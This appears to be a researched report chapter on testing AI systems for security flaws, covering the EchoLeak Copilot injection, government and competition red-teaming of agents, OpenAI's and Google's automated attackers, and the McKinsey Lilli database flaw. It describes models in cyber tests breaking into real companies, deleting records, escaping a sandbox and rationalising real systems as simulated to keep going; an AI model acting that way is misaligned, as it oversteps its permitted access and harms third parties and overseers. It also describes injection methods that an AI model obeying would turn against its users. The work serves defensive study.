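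The discovery of more problems in May is more encouraging. Someone kept looking after the first repair, which led to a better one. If Microsoft had declared the flaw fixed in April, some version of the attack might have remained possible. In the meantime, though, customers stayed exposed to a flaw that Microsoft knew about.

### The evidence that no customer was affected

Microsoft told Goldman that Aim had reported the problem in time to fix it before it affected customers. Microsoft also reported no exploitation by real attackers in its official notice, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Other sources seem to confirm this but add little independent evidence. Aim Security's *EchoLeak* and Ravia both cite Microsoft's confirmation, and Ravia adds that Aim knew of no affected customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) includes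 an entry that the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded three days after disclosure. The entry reads "Exploitation: none" and doesn't describe any investigation.

Nobody has published evidence that attackers used the flaw, but that doesn't prove that none did. Microsoft is in the best position to know, because Copilot runs on its servers and the stolen data would have passed through a Microsoft service, which may have kept logs. However, the company hasn't publicly explained what it searched for or how far back its records went. An affected customer would have had trouble noticing an attack, since the e-mail looked harmless and Copilot's answer didn't mention it.

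In their subtitle, Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in a production system, but the only known attackers were researchers. On MITRE ATLAS's scale of evidence, the flaw would count as "demonstrated", not "realized".

### What the discovery shows about Microsoft's own testing

EchoLeak shows that Microsoft's internal work had not closed this route by January 2025, but it is much less clear why. The red team may never have attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot through e-mail. It may have tested the defences separately and found each one good enough, or it may have found the problem and failed to get it fixed. Microsoft lists "Microsoft Copilot" among the systems its red team has worked on, but it uses that name for several products and doesn't say which attacks the team tried.

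Microsoft knew about this kind of flaw and had built defences against it, but still missed a combination that defeated them. The red team's own paper describes a hypothetical e-mail assistant with nearly the same flaw: a stranger's e-mail gives the model instructions, and the harm comes through a link. An outside researcher had found an earlier version in the same product in February 2024, which Microsoft fixed that July. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), that attack also began with an e-mail and hid data from the victim's inbox in a link, but the victim had to click it. Willison had seen similar attacks in a dozen products, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025). An assessor who lists "indirect prompt injection" in a threat model therefore still has the harder task of finding the combinations that get past the defences.

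The outsiders also had advantages. Aim could spend three months on one product, while Microsoft's team averaged about two new operations a week in 2025. Aim sells protection for AI systems, so a famous flaw in a Microsoft product was valuable publicity. Outsiders rarely publicise the products they fail to break, so the public would have heard the same story if ten companies had each spent three months on Copilot and only Aim had succeeded.

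One missed flaw also doesn't show how many others the red team caught. The public record leaves open whether the team stopped, say, fifty similar attacks before launch, which would make EchoLeak a rare failure in a useful programme, or stopped none, which would mean the programme did little against this threat.

A fair judgement of Microsoft should also consider that it invites outsiders to report flaws. In this case they did so, apparently before criminals found the same route. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, according to the company's 2026 report, which doesn't break down how many were valid or concerned AI. In July 2026 the company also announced funding for 18 university laboratories and a network of outside specialists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats* reports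 that the specialists will help with red teaming in niche areas. Even so, outside reporting works only if someone willing to report a flaw finds it before an attacker does.

Aim's two accounts conflict on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack, but in a shorter Q&A, Aim says that companies could configure Copilot to ignore e-mails from outside. If the Q&A is right, a customer could have avoided the risk without knowing any details of EchoLeak. A data flow diagram would have shown strangers' e-mails and confidential files entering the same prompt, and the customer could have made Copilot ignore those e-mails, though it would then have been unable to summarise messages from clients.

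Microsoft could make its programme easier to judge by publishing, for each year, how many serious flaws in released AI products its own staff found and how many came from outsiders. EchoLeak would look like an exception if staff had found 95% of those flaws, but not if they had found only 5%. The figures would still leave out unreported flaws, whose number researchers can only estimate.

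## Government and public tests of AI agents

Aim Labs found EchoLeak by spending three months on one product. Government institutes and researchers have measured how much such tailored effort helps by testing an AI agent against a standard set of attacks, then against attacks designed for that agent. They sometimes repeat each attack many times.

### The US agent-hijacking test

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute (part of NIST, and since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) published a test of how easily outsiders could take over an AI agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* uses the term "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

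The institute used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat application Slack and a bank, each with its own tools. In every scenario the agent has a legitimate task, but some of the data it reads contains instructions for a different task, called the injection task. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the day's e-mails, and one of them might contain an instruction to send a login code to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task.

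CAISI's staff also added three kinds of harm that AgentDojo lacked: running a program from an untrusted address, sending a user's files to an unknown recipient, and sending personalised phishing e-mails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently obeyed in all three cases.

The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, now several generations old. At the time, the model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's standard attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from the US institute and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random sample of the workspace tasks and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

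The team held some tasks back when writing the attacks, so the rise can't come from attacks that worked only on the tasks used to write them. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they exploited weaknesses in the model more than in the office environment. This puts the recruiters' employer at greater risk, because an attacker could practise on the same model elsewhere and would need to know little about the recruiting assistant.

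CAISI doesn't report how long the red team worked or how many of its ideas failed, so the result doesn't show how much effort such an attack takes. But an owner who ran only the standard attacks would have missed most of the problem.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

CAISI also tested five injection tasks, ranging from an innocuous e-mail to a scheme that steals files, deletes them and demands a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the risk varied greatly between tasks. Getting the agent to run a malicious script often worked and could do great damage, while stealing files worked less often. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

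If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each e-mail is an independent try with a 2% success rate, an attacker who sends 25 has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.98^25) of succeeding at least once, so an attack that looks negligible in a single test is a serious threat when it can be repeated.

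However, the formula doesn't fit CAISI's own result. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on every try, the chance of 25 failures in a row would be less than one in a billion, and the average success rate would have risen to almost 100%. The average reached only 80% because some attacks work far better than others, and repeating an attack that never works doesn't help. Five hypothetical attacks with success rates of 100%, 100%, 60%, 25% and 0% per try would average 57% on the first try and 80% after 25.

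The same thing happened to Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the measured rates:

| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula is nearly right for ten attempts but badly wrong for a hundred, because by then attacks have already succeeded against the easy targets and the remaining ones are much harder than average.

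Repeated attacks can also succeed more often than they would if each attempt were independent, because people learn from failed attempts. According to VentureBeat, the testing company Promptfoo jailbroke GPT-5.2 in 4.3% of cases at first, but in 78.5% when the attack could continue over several conversational turns.

Attempts on different companies aren't independent either if the companies use the same product. If a thousand employers use the same recruiting assistant, a CV that fools one will probably fool many others. The average number of victims may be the same as with independent attempts, but there would usually be none and occasionally hundreds.

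### What a clean result rules out

Testers can also use the formula in reverse to find how high the true success rate could be if all n attempts fail. At 95% confidence, the upper limit is the p for which (1 − p)^n equals 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates p is roughly 3/n. If 300 attempts all fail, the true rate could still be about 1%.

Anthropic reported no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with its newer model Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one attempt, the true success rate of attacks could still be about 2.3%.

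Willison (2026) discusses a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed. By the 3/n rule, that would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.05%. He still wouldn't use such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. The rule doesn't cover that risk, since it applies only to further attempts of the same kind by attackers of the same skill.

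### Fixed against adaptive attacks

Testers write a fixed attack in advance and use it unchanged, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

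Two of the defences resemble what a company might add to its own assistant. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz repaired their chatbot with similar markers, which is another reason to treat their 15% as a lower limit.

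Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack seemed most likely to break each defence and allowed themselves plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort or money a criminal would need to break it. A defence they broke may still stop careless attackers, but its owner can't treat the near-zero success rate of old attacks as evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

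### Two public competitions

Public competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that Gray Swan ran with the UK institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants attacked anonymised agents that had simulated tools, either through chat or by planting instructions in data. In one scenario, they had to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

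*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor limited to indirect injection. Its attackers usually had to hide the harm as well as cause it. For example, a planted e-mail might make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would miss the deadline without noticing anything wrong.

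| | 2025 competition | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | About 272,000 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Range between models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

The range for 2025 comes from a Gray Swan competition in which participants broke every model in every scenario. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. These averages must use a different denominator from the table, because their combined rate is 12.7%, well above the rate for any single model. The gap between them still suggests that an assessor who only types hostile prompts into the chat window will miss the more effective attacks, which are indirect.

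In the successor, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5%. At that rate, a tester who stopped after 100 attempts would have about a 60% chance of finding nothing. In about 12,000 attempts, participants attacked it successfully in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Successes on each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas.

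Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A standard test built from attacks on weak models can therefore give a strong model a perfect score even though other attacks would work on it. Generic attacks are still useful. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a company that tried it could find a serious flaw with little effort.

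CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that, in the centre's own tests, models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading US models. CAISI is a US government body judging foreign competitors, so independent data are useful, but the competition data only partly support its finding. Attackers succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced, but their success rate was highest against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

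### Newer models and a stronger attacker

Recent models resist attacks from these competitions much better. Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for a Gray Swan benchmark in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases on the first attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt success rates were 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

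Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors'. In OpenAI's own tests, indirect attacks on Sol had an average success rate of 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Both figures may be correct, since they come from different attacks, but a buyer who sees only one could get a very different impression of the model.

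Part of the improvement probably comes from training on similar attacks. Gray Swan gives AI companies the successful attacks on their own models so they can train defences, and holds other attacks back for later tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developer Reflection used Gray Swan material, including prompt injection tasks, to train its open model. This is a good use of a competition because the findings reach people who can act on them, but it also means that an old benchmark increasingly measures resistance to attacks developers already know.

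Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether the rates would stay low against a better attacker. The Google DeepMind team had groups of AI agents search for injections in 100 simulated scenarios and share what they learned. An attack succeeded if the target made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request.

Three of Google's smaller models ran the attack against Gemini 4 Argon and failed in all 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each. By the 3/n rule, that result would put the upper limit on their success rate at about 3%. A separate analysis gives the best of the three a success rate of about 1%. When Argon ran the attack against itself, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget of up to 320. With the same budget, it succeeded in 99% of scenarios against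 each of three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The target and the scenarios stayed the same throughout, and only the attacker improved. A test that found no flaws can therefore go out of date even if the owner doesn't change the system, because attackers will get better models too.

### From a test rate to a deployed product

In several ways, attacks were easier in these experiments than they would be in practice. Participants in the successor competition could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. EchoLeak's discoverers had to work out much of that. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their success rates an upper bound for attacks that have only one turn to succeed.

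Products also have defences outside the model. VentureBeat reports a 31% hijacking rate for Anthropic's browser agent before its safeguards engaged. Kurakin and colleagues switched off such defences in their main experiment. They also used mostly harmless goals, such as logging someone's blood pressure, which a model might follow more readily than an order to steal files. In a smaller test with Google's defences on, a version of their attack broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. An existing public attack succeeded in 2. This test used different scenarios and a weaker attacker than the main experiment, so its results don't show how much of the protection came from the outside defences.

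Other features make the rates too low. Competition averages include clumsy attempts by beginners, while a criminal can start with the best attack that anyone has found. In the successor competition, participants also couldn't follow up on an agent's reply. And a busy agent may read thousands of outside documents a day, and even at a 0.5% success rate, five of every thousand hostile documents would succeed.

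The rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting break-ins. The ranking of models stayed largely stable during the successor competition, and a company choosing between two models could reasonably consider a tenfold difference. To estimate its own risk, the recruiters' employer would have to attack its own assistant with the usual protections on and the real tools connected to test accounts.

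The assessment would also have to establish how many attempts an attacker gets. If a hostile CV has a 2% chance of working, limiting each applicant to three submissions instead of 25 would cut the chance of at least one success from about 40% to 6%. The limit would help much less if anyone could buy the assistant, because an attacker could test CVs on their own copy and submit only one that worked.

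## How OpenAI and Google keep testing their own products

OpenAI and Google attack their own assistants continuously, because a single test soon goes out of date. They find an attack that works, train the model to resist it or add a safeguard, release the change, and attack again. OpenAI has described this cycle for a browser agent already in use, giving one example but no measurements. Google has published detailed measurements, but they cover models without the finished product's protections.

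### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI launched the web browser ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025. In its agent mode, a model views web pages, clicks and types as the user would, including on sites where the user is logged in. OpenAI's post *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (22 December 2025) explains how the company searches for injections that could take over this agent.

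OpenAI trained a language model to be the attacker. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different approaches and training makes it more likely to repeat those that succeed. One attack goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker writes a text to plant somewhere, such as in an e-mail.
2. A simulator works out what the browser agent would do on reading it.
3. The attacker gets a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the text and tries again, several times if necessary.
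4. The attacker commits to a final version, and the result becomes part of its training.

OpenAI has an advantage over outsiders because it can read the record of the agent's reasoning, which it doesn't show them. After a failed attack, the record might show that the agent nearly forwarded a file before deciding to ask the user first. Someone who sees only that the attack failed can't tell how close it came.

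In OpenAI's published example, the attacker put a hostile e-mail in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the e-mail, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. It never wrote the reply. OpenAI says its attacker can also steer the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, whereas most earlier automated tools could only provoke a specific phrase or a single action.

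OpenAI then uses the successful attacks to train new versions of the agent to ignore the planted instructions and carry on with the user's task, concentrating on the attacks that still work. Its engineers also use records of the attacks to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring. When the automated attacker found a new class of attacks, OpenAI responded with a security update that included a retrained model for all Atlas users.

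### Whether OpenAI found the attacks first

OpenAI writes that it is discovering new attack strategies "before they show up in the wild". Its evidence is that some of them had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is a good sign that the automated attacker finds things people miss, but outside reports include only attacks that someone noticed and chose to publish. OpenAI also says it looks for attacks across its products, which could provide better evidence, but it doesn't describe checking whether anyone had already used these strategies.

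OpenAI did all the measuring itself, and the post mentions no outside check. It also doesn't give the number of attacks found, their success rate before and after the update, or the time each repair took. The post is fairly convincing evidence that OpenAI finds flaws and acts on them, but much less convincing evidence that it found them before attackers did. Readers also can't tell whether the update would stop a reworded version of the resignation e-mail.

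These attacks also worked on a product already in use, since Atlas had been available for two months by the time of the post. Outsiders had demonstrated other injections within days of its release. On 23 October, Fortune (2025) reported that a user had shown how a web page could make the agent put malicious links on the user's clipboard. OpenAI's claim to be first can therefore apply only to particular strategies.

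OpenAI expects that nobody will ever fully solve prompt injection. It advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task doesn't require access, and to give it narrow instructions.

OpenAI's 2026 test figure for GPT-5.6 Sol can't show how much this cycle of attack and retraining has achieved, because the Atlas post gives no earlier figure to compare it with.

### Google's e-mail and calendar tests

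Google's researchers published the kind of figures that OpenAI left out. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that Google DeepMind runs on past, current and future versions of Gemini. The team found its first successful injections by hand, but the models changed too quickly and their outputs varied too much for manual testing to keep up.

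In the main scenario, a user's conversation with Gemini contains a secret, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest e-mail, which comes from an attacker. The attack succeeds only if Gemini uses its e-mail tool to send the correct secret to the attacker's address. In the calendar version, the attacker shares an event with the user, and the attack succeeds only if Gemini copies the secret into the event's description.

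The attacker knows neither the number nor the conversation, so the same text has to work on many users. For each scenario, the researchers created 2,000 prompts with invented conversations, developed attacks on some of them and measured success on others. They used three automated methods:

- *TAP* ("tree of attacks with pruning") writes many versions of an attack and develops the most promising ones further.
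- *Actor-Critic* uses one model to write attacks and another to suggest improvements.
- *Beam Search* adds random fragments of text to a plain request and keeps those that make Gemini more likely to obey.

At least one attack method succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 more than 70% of the time in every setting. A highly successful attack cost less than $10 to create.

Google then used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacks. The team generated thousands of successful attacks and paired them with safe responses, in which Gemini did what the user had asked and ignored the rest. These pairs became part of the training for Gemini 2.5. They included attacks through the e-mail tool but none through the calendar tool, so the calendar test shows whether the resistance carried over to a new tool. The success rates for stealing a passport number were:

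| Attack method | E-mail, Gemini 2.0 | E-mail, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of about 47%, though the fall is in percentage points, from an average of 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, which still succeeded against the calendar 94.6% of the time.

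All these attacks were designed for the model they were tested on. The team had first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed for Gemini 2.0. The success rate of these old attacks fell from 92% to 18%, and Shi and colleagues admit that they would have overestimated the new model's security if they had stopped there. The 18% isn't directly comparable with the 94.6%, because the 18% covers many attacks through five other tools and the 94.6% is for the best single attack in one scenario. But the gap is similar to the one CAISI found when it designed new attacks for Claude.

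Part of the explanation may be that Gemini 2.5 is a more capable model, and a model that is better at following a user's instructions can also be better at following an attacker's. TAP writes its attacks in ordinary language, while training worked best against Beam Search, whose random fragments look nothing like ordinary writing. A company that upgrades to a more capable model can't assume the new one is harder to attack.

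In the calendar test, a short warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information helped more than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0, which hadn't had the training, and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which had. But the warning also interferes with legitimate work. A user may want Gemini to send a passport number to a travel agent, and a recruiting assistant that never discloses applicants' details can't forward a CV to the hiring manager.

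It is hard to tell from these figures how often such an attack would work against an actual Gemini user, because the researchers attacked the model without the product's other safeguards and assumed that it always read the hostile text. Google was also testing its own model, although it would probably not have published the 94.6% figure if it had wanted only good publicity.

Both models are now out of date. Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment with Gemini 4 Argon differed too much from the earlier tests to show a trend, but it also found that a model looks much safer when tested against a weak attacker than against a strong one.

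### When to test again

A passed test applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards. If the company changes any of these, it has a new, untested system.

The clearest reason to test again is the release of a new model. Google tests each version of Gemini, and some new models also go to outside testers. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for government testing before deploying them. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), the department removed the details from its site within a week. A company that uses a supplier's model should also test again when the supplier changes the version, which can happen without any change to the company's own code.

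The risk from adding a new tool is easier to overlook. Google's training cut TAP's success rate by almost half for e-mail, but by only about five percentage points for the calendar tool, which the training did not include. If the recruiters' employer tested its assistant with e-mail and then connected it to the calendar, the e-mail result would be a poor guide to the risk the calendar adds.

Reported attacks can also prompt a test. OpenAI says it can reproduce attacks seen on its products and use them to improve its defences. Such tests are well targeted, but they help only if someone has noticed and described an attack.

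Some assessments run on a fixed schedule instead. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A scheduled date may come months after an important change, so it can't replace the other triggers. But scheduled assessments also catch changes nobody announces, such as attackers switching to better models.

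After any of these triggers, a company can rerun its old attacks with little effort. Any attack that works reveals a flaw, but if they all fail, the company still has to spend time on new ones, as Google's 18% figure shows.

### Tests that broke into real companies

Testing can itself do harm. AI developers measure how well their models can hack, usually by asking a model to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. They often switch off the safeguards of the released product to see everything the model can do. This is safe only if the model can't reach real computers. In 2026 three developers disclosed that their models had done so:

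| Company | Date of disclosure | Organisations entered | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three | The company's own review |
| Meta | 5 August | One | Confirmed after a news report |
| Anthropic | 9 September | At least one more | A further review by the company |
| Google | 18 September | Three | Confirmed after a news report |

All three developers had used the same outside testing company, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but the connection was open. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters (2026). ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular said Google's case involved the same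 problem and that it had fixed all known issues. A mistake by one outside tester can therefore affect several developers at once.

Cutting off internet access doesn't always contain the models being tested. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw and had then broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

The harm varied. In Anthropic's most serious case, the model got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that the model also deleted records, which the July post doesn't mention. According to an unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Meta's model changed the internal systems of the company it entered. Google's model reportedly took no information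 (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended, with Gemini stopping by itself in all three cases. That description is generous, because Gemini stopped only after it had entered three companies' systems. Google's tests took place in May and Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but the public learned of Google's case only in September, through the *Wall Street Journal*.

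### How the break-ins went unnoticed

Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, identified the three incidents the next day and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed anything.

The review covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally checked only a sample of such records afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have missed all six about 96% of the time. Even the full review missed a set of records, including those of a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found that incident in August, then searched about 481 million records and reported no other case that was as serious.

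The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The review began only after another company's disclosure, which supports this argument. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, also checked its own evaluations and found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in an initial scan.

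### A faulty test and a flaw in the model

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a flaw in the models, because the models had repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the run by Claude Mythos 5, the worst-behaved model, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now thinks its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were too willing to risk harm to finish a task.

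When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These rates may not predict behaviour on real systems, because the newer models acted only after their output described the environment as simulated, which was correct this time.

Anthropic's checks before release had not indicated a problem this serious. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems, though it has since added one. A well-funded developer's regular assessments thus missed a serious flaw, which came to light only because another part of the testing had gone wrong.

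### What Anthropic and Google changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own, while it added others:

- A monitor now blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.
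- High-risk internal tests run in more strongly isolated environments.
- Outside testers must check the isolation before every evaluation and watch each run as it happens.
- They must also confirm that each task has a solution, because a model that can't solve a task inside the test is more likely to look elsewhere.
- Prompts must state which systems the model may attack, and must forbid internet access instead of merely stating that there is none.

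Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and records. Telecom Talk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* reports that Google informed the three companies and worked with its testing partner on changes to the tests.

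Some of these precautions also suit much smaller tests. If the recruiters' employer tests whether a hostile CV can make its assistant e-mail applicants' details to a stranger, a successful attack on the live system would be a real data breach. The testers should use invented applicants and a mail server that can't deliver outside the company, and check both before the first attempt. OpenAI's simulator serves a similar purpose. But the more a test differs from the live system, the less it can reveal about flaws such as EchoLeak, which depended on how one Microsoft service forwarded requests.

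## The flaw that McKinsey's scanners missed

An attacker can take control of an AI system without manipulating its model. The consulting firm McKinsey introduced Lilli, an internal AI platform, in July 2023. Consultants use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare presentations. According to McKinsey, 72% of the firm was active on Lilli about a year later and sent it more than 500,000 prompts a month. On 28 February 2026, an automated agent run by the security start-up CodeWall got into Lilli's database through an ordinary programming mistake, without logging in.

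### A way in through the search records

CodeWall, the attacker, published the fullest account, *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. Its agent started with a domain name and no password. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints, the addresses at which Lilli accepts requests from other software. Twenty-two of them didn't require a login. One of these recorded users' searches in the database and was open to SQL injection, the database attack that David C compares with prompt injection.

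Lilli's developers had used the standard defence, the parameterised query, but it protected only half of each request. Web applications often send data as JSON, a format that pairs field names with values. A search might look like this:

`{"query": "steel prices", "office": "Lisbon"}`

To record it, an application could build this command:

`INSERT INTO searches (query, office) VALUES (?, ?)`

The question marks are placeholders for "steel prices" and "Lisbon", so a hostile value there does no harm. But a placeholder can't stand for a column name, because the database needs the column names to prepare the command. Lilli's software copied the field names straight from the request into the command, so an attacker could replace "office" with SQL and the database would run it. Developers can prevent this by accepting only field names from a fixed list.

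An automated scanner typically takes a normal request, replaces each value with hostile text, such as a stray quotation mark, and looks for a database error or an unusual delay. If it changes "steel prices" and "Lisbon" but leaves "query" and "office" alone, none of its tests will reveal the flaw. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, an independent commentary (Kiledjian, 2026), says that most security tools and methods concentrate on values in this way. CodeWall says that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, also missed the flaw. It doesn't give the settings it used, so this is evidence only about that scan.

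CodeWall's agent noticed that the database's error messages repeated, word for word, the field names it had sent, a sign that the names were reaching the database command unchecked. It made fifteen attempts, learning more about the command from each error, until live data came back. It then used a second flaw, a missing check on who may see which record, to read individual employees' search histories. Paul Price, CodeWall's founder, told The Stack, a technology news site, that the break-in took two hours and cost $20 in model usage.

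### Control over the prompts

Lilli's database included the system prompts that determined how it answered, which sources it cited and what it refused to do. CodeWall says the flaw allowed writing as well as reading, so an attacker could have changed those prompts with one command in one web request. CodeWall's post counts 95 "configs", which include both prompts and model settings, though most later accounts report them as 95 system prompts.

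An attacker could have added a sentence telling Lilli to treat pending lawsuits as unimportant when comparing takeover targets. Consultants would then have received well-written reports that left out a good reason not to buy. Another sentence could have made Lilli put confidential details into text that consultants paste into client documents.

Defences against prompt injection would not have helped, because the model would have been following what looked like its operator's real instructions. Training a model to prioritise those instructions would even have helped the attacker. Checks on new code would also have missed the change, since nobody would have changed any code.

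CodeWall doesn't claim to have altered a prompt, but it says that such a change leaves no trace in the logs. Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because some companies log changes to their databases or keep earlier versions of their settings. Whether an attacker could have rewritten the prompts also depended on the permissions of the database account that the application used, and CodeWall published no details of those permissions.

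### Nine days from discovery to publication

CodeWall gives these dates up to 9 March:

- *28 February:* The agent finds the flaw and documents 27 findings.
- *1 March:* CodeWall e-mails McKinsey a summary.
- *2 March:* McKinsey's head of information security replies and asks for detailed evidence. The same day, McKinsey closes the open endpoints, takes a development environment offline and blocks public access to the documentation.
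- *9 March:* CodeWall publishes its account. Price says that McKinsey corrected a draft and agreed to the date.
- *11 March:* McKinsey publishes a statement.

The repair was far quicker than Microsoft's repair of EchoLeak, but SQL injection is also a much easier flaw to fix.

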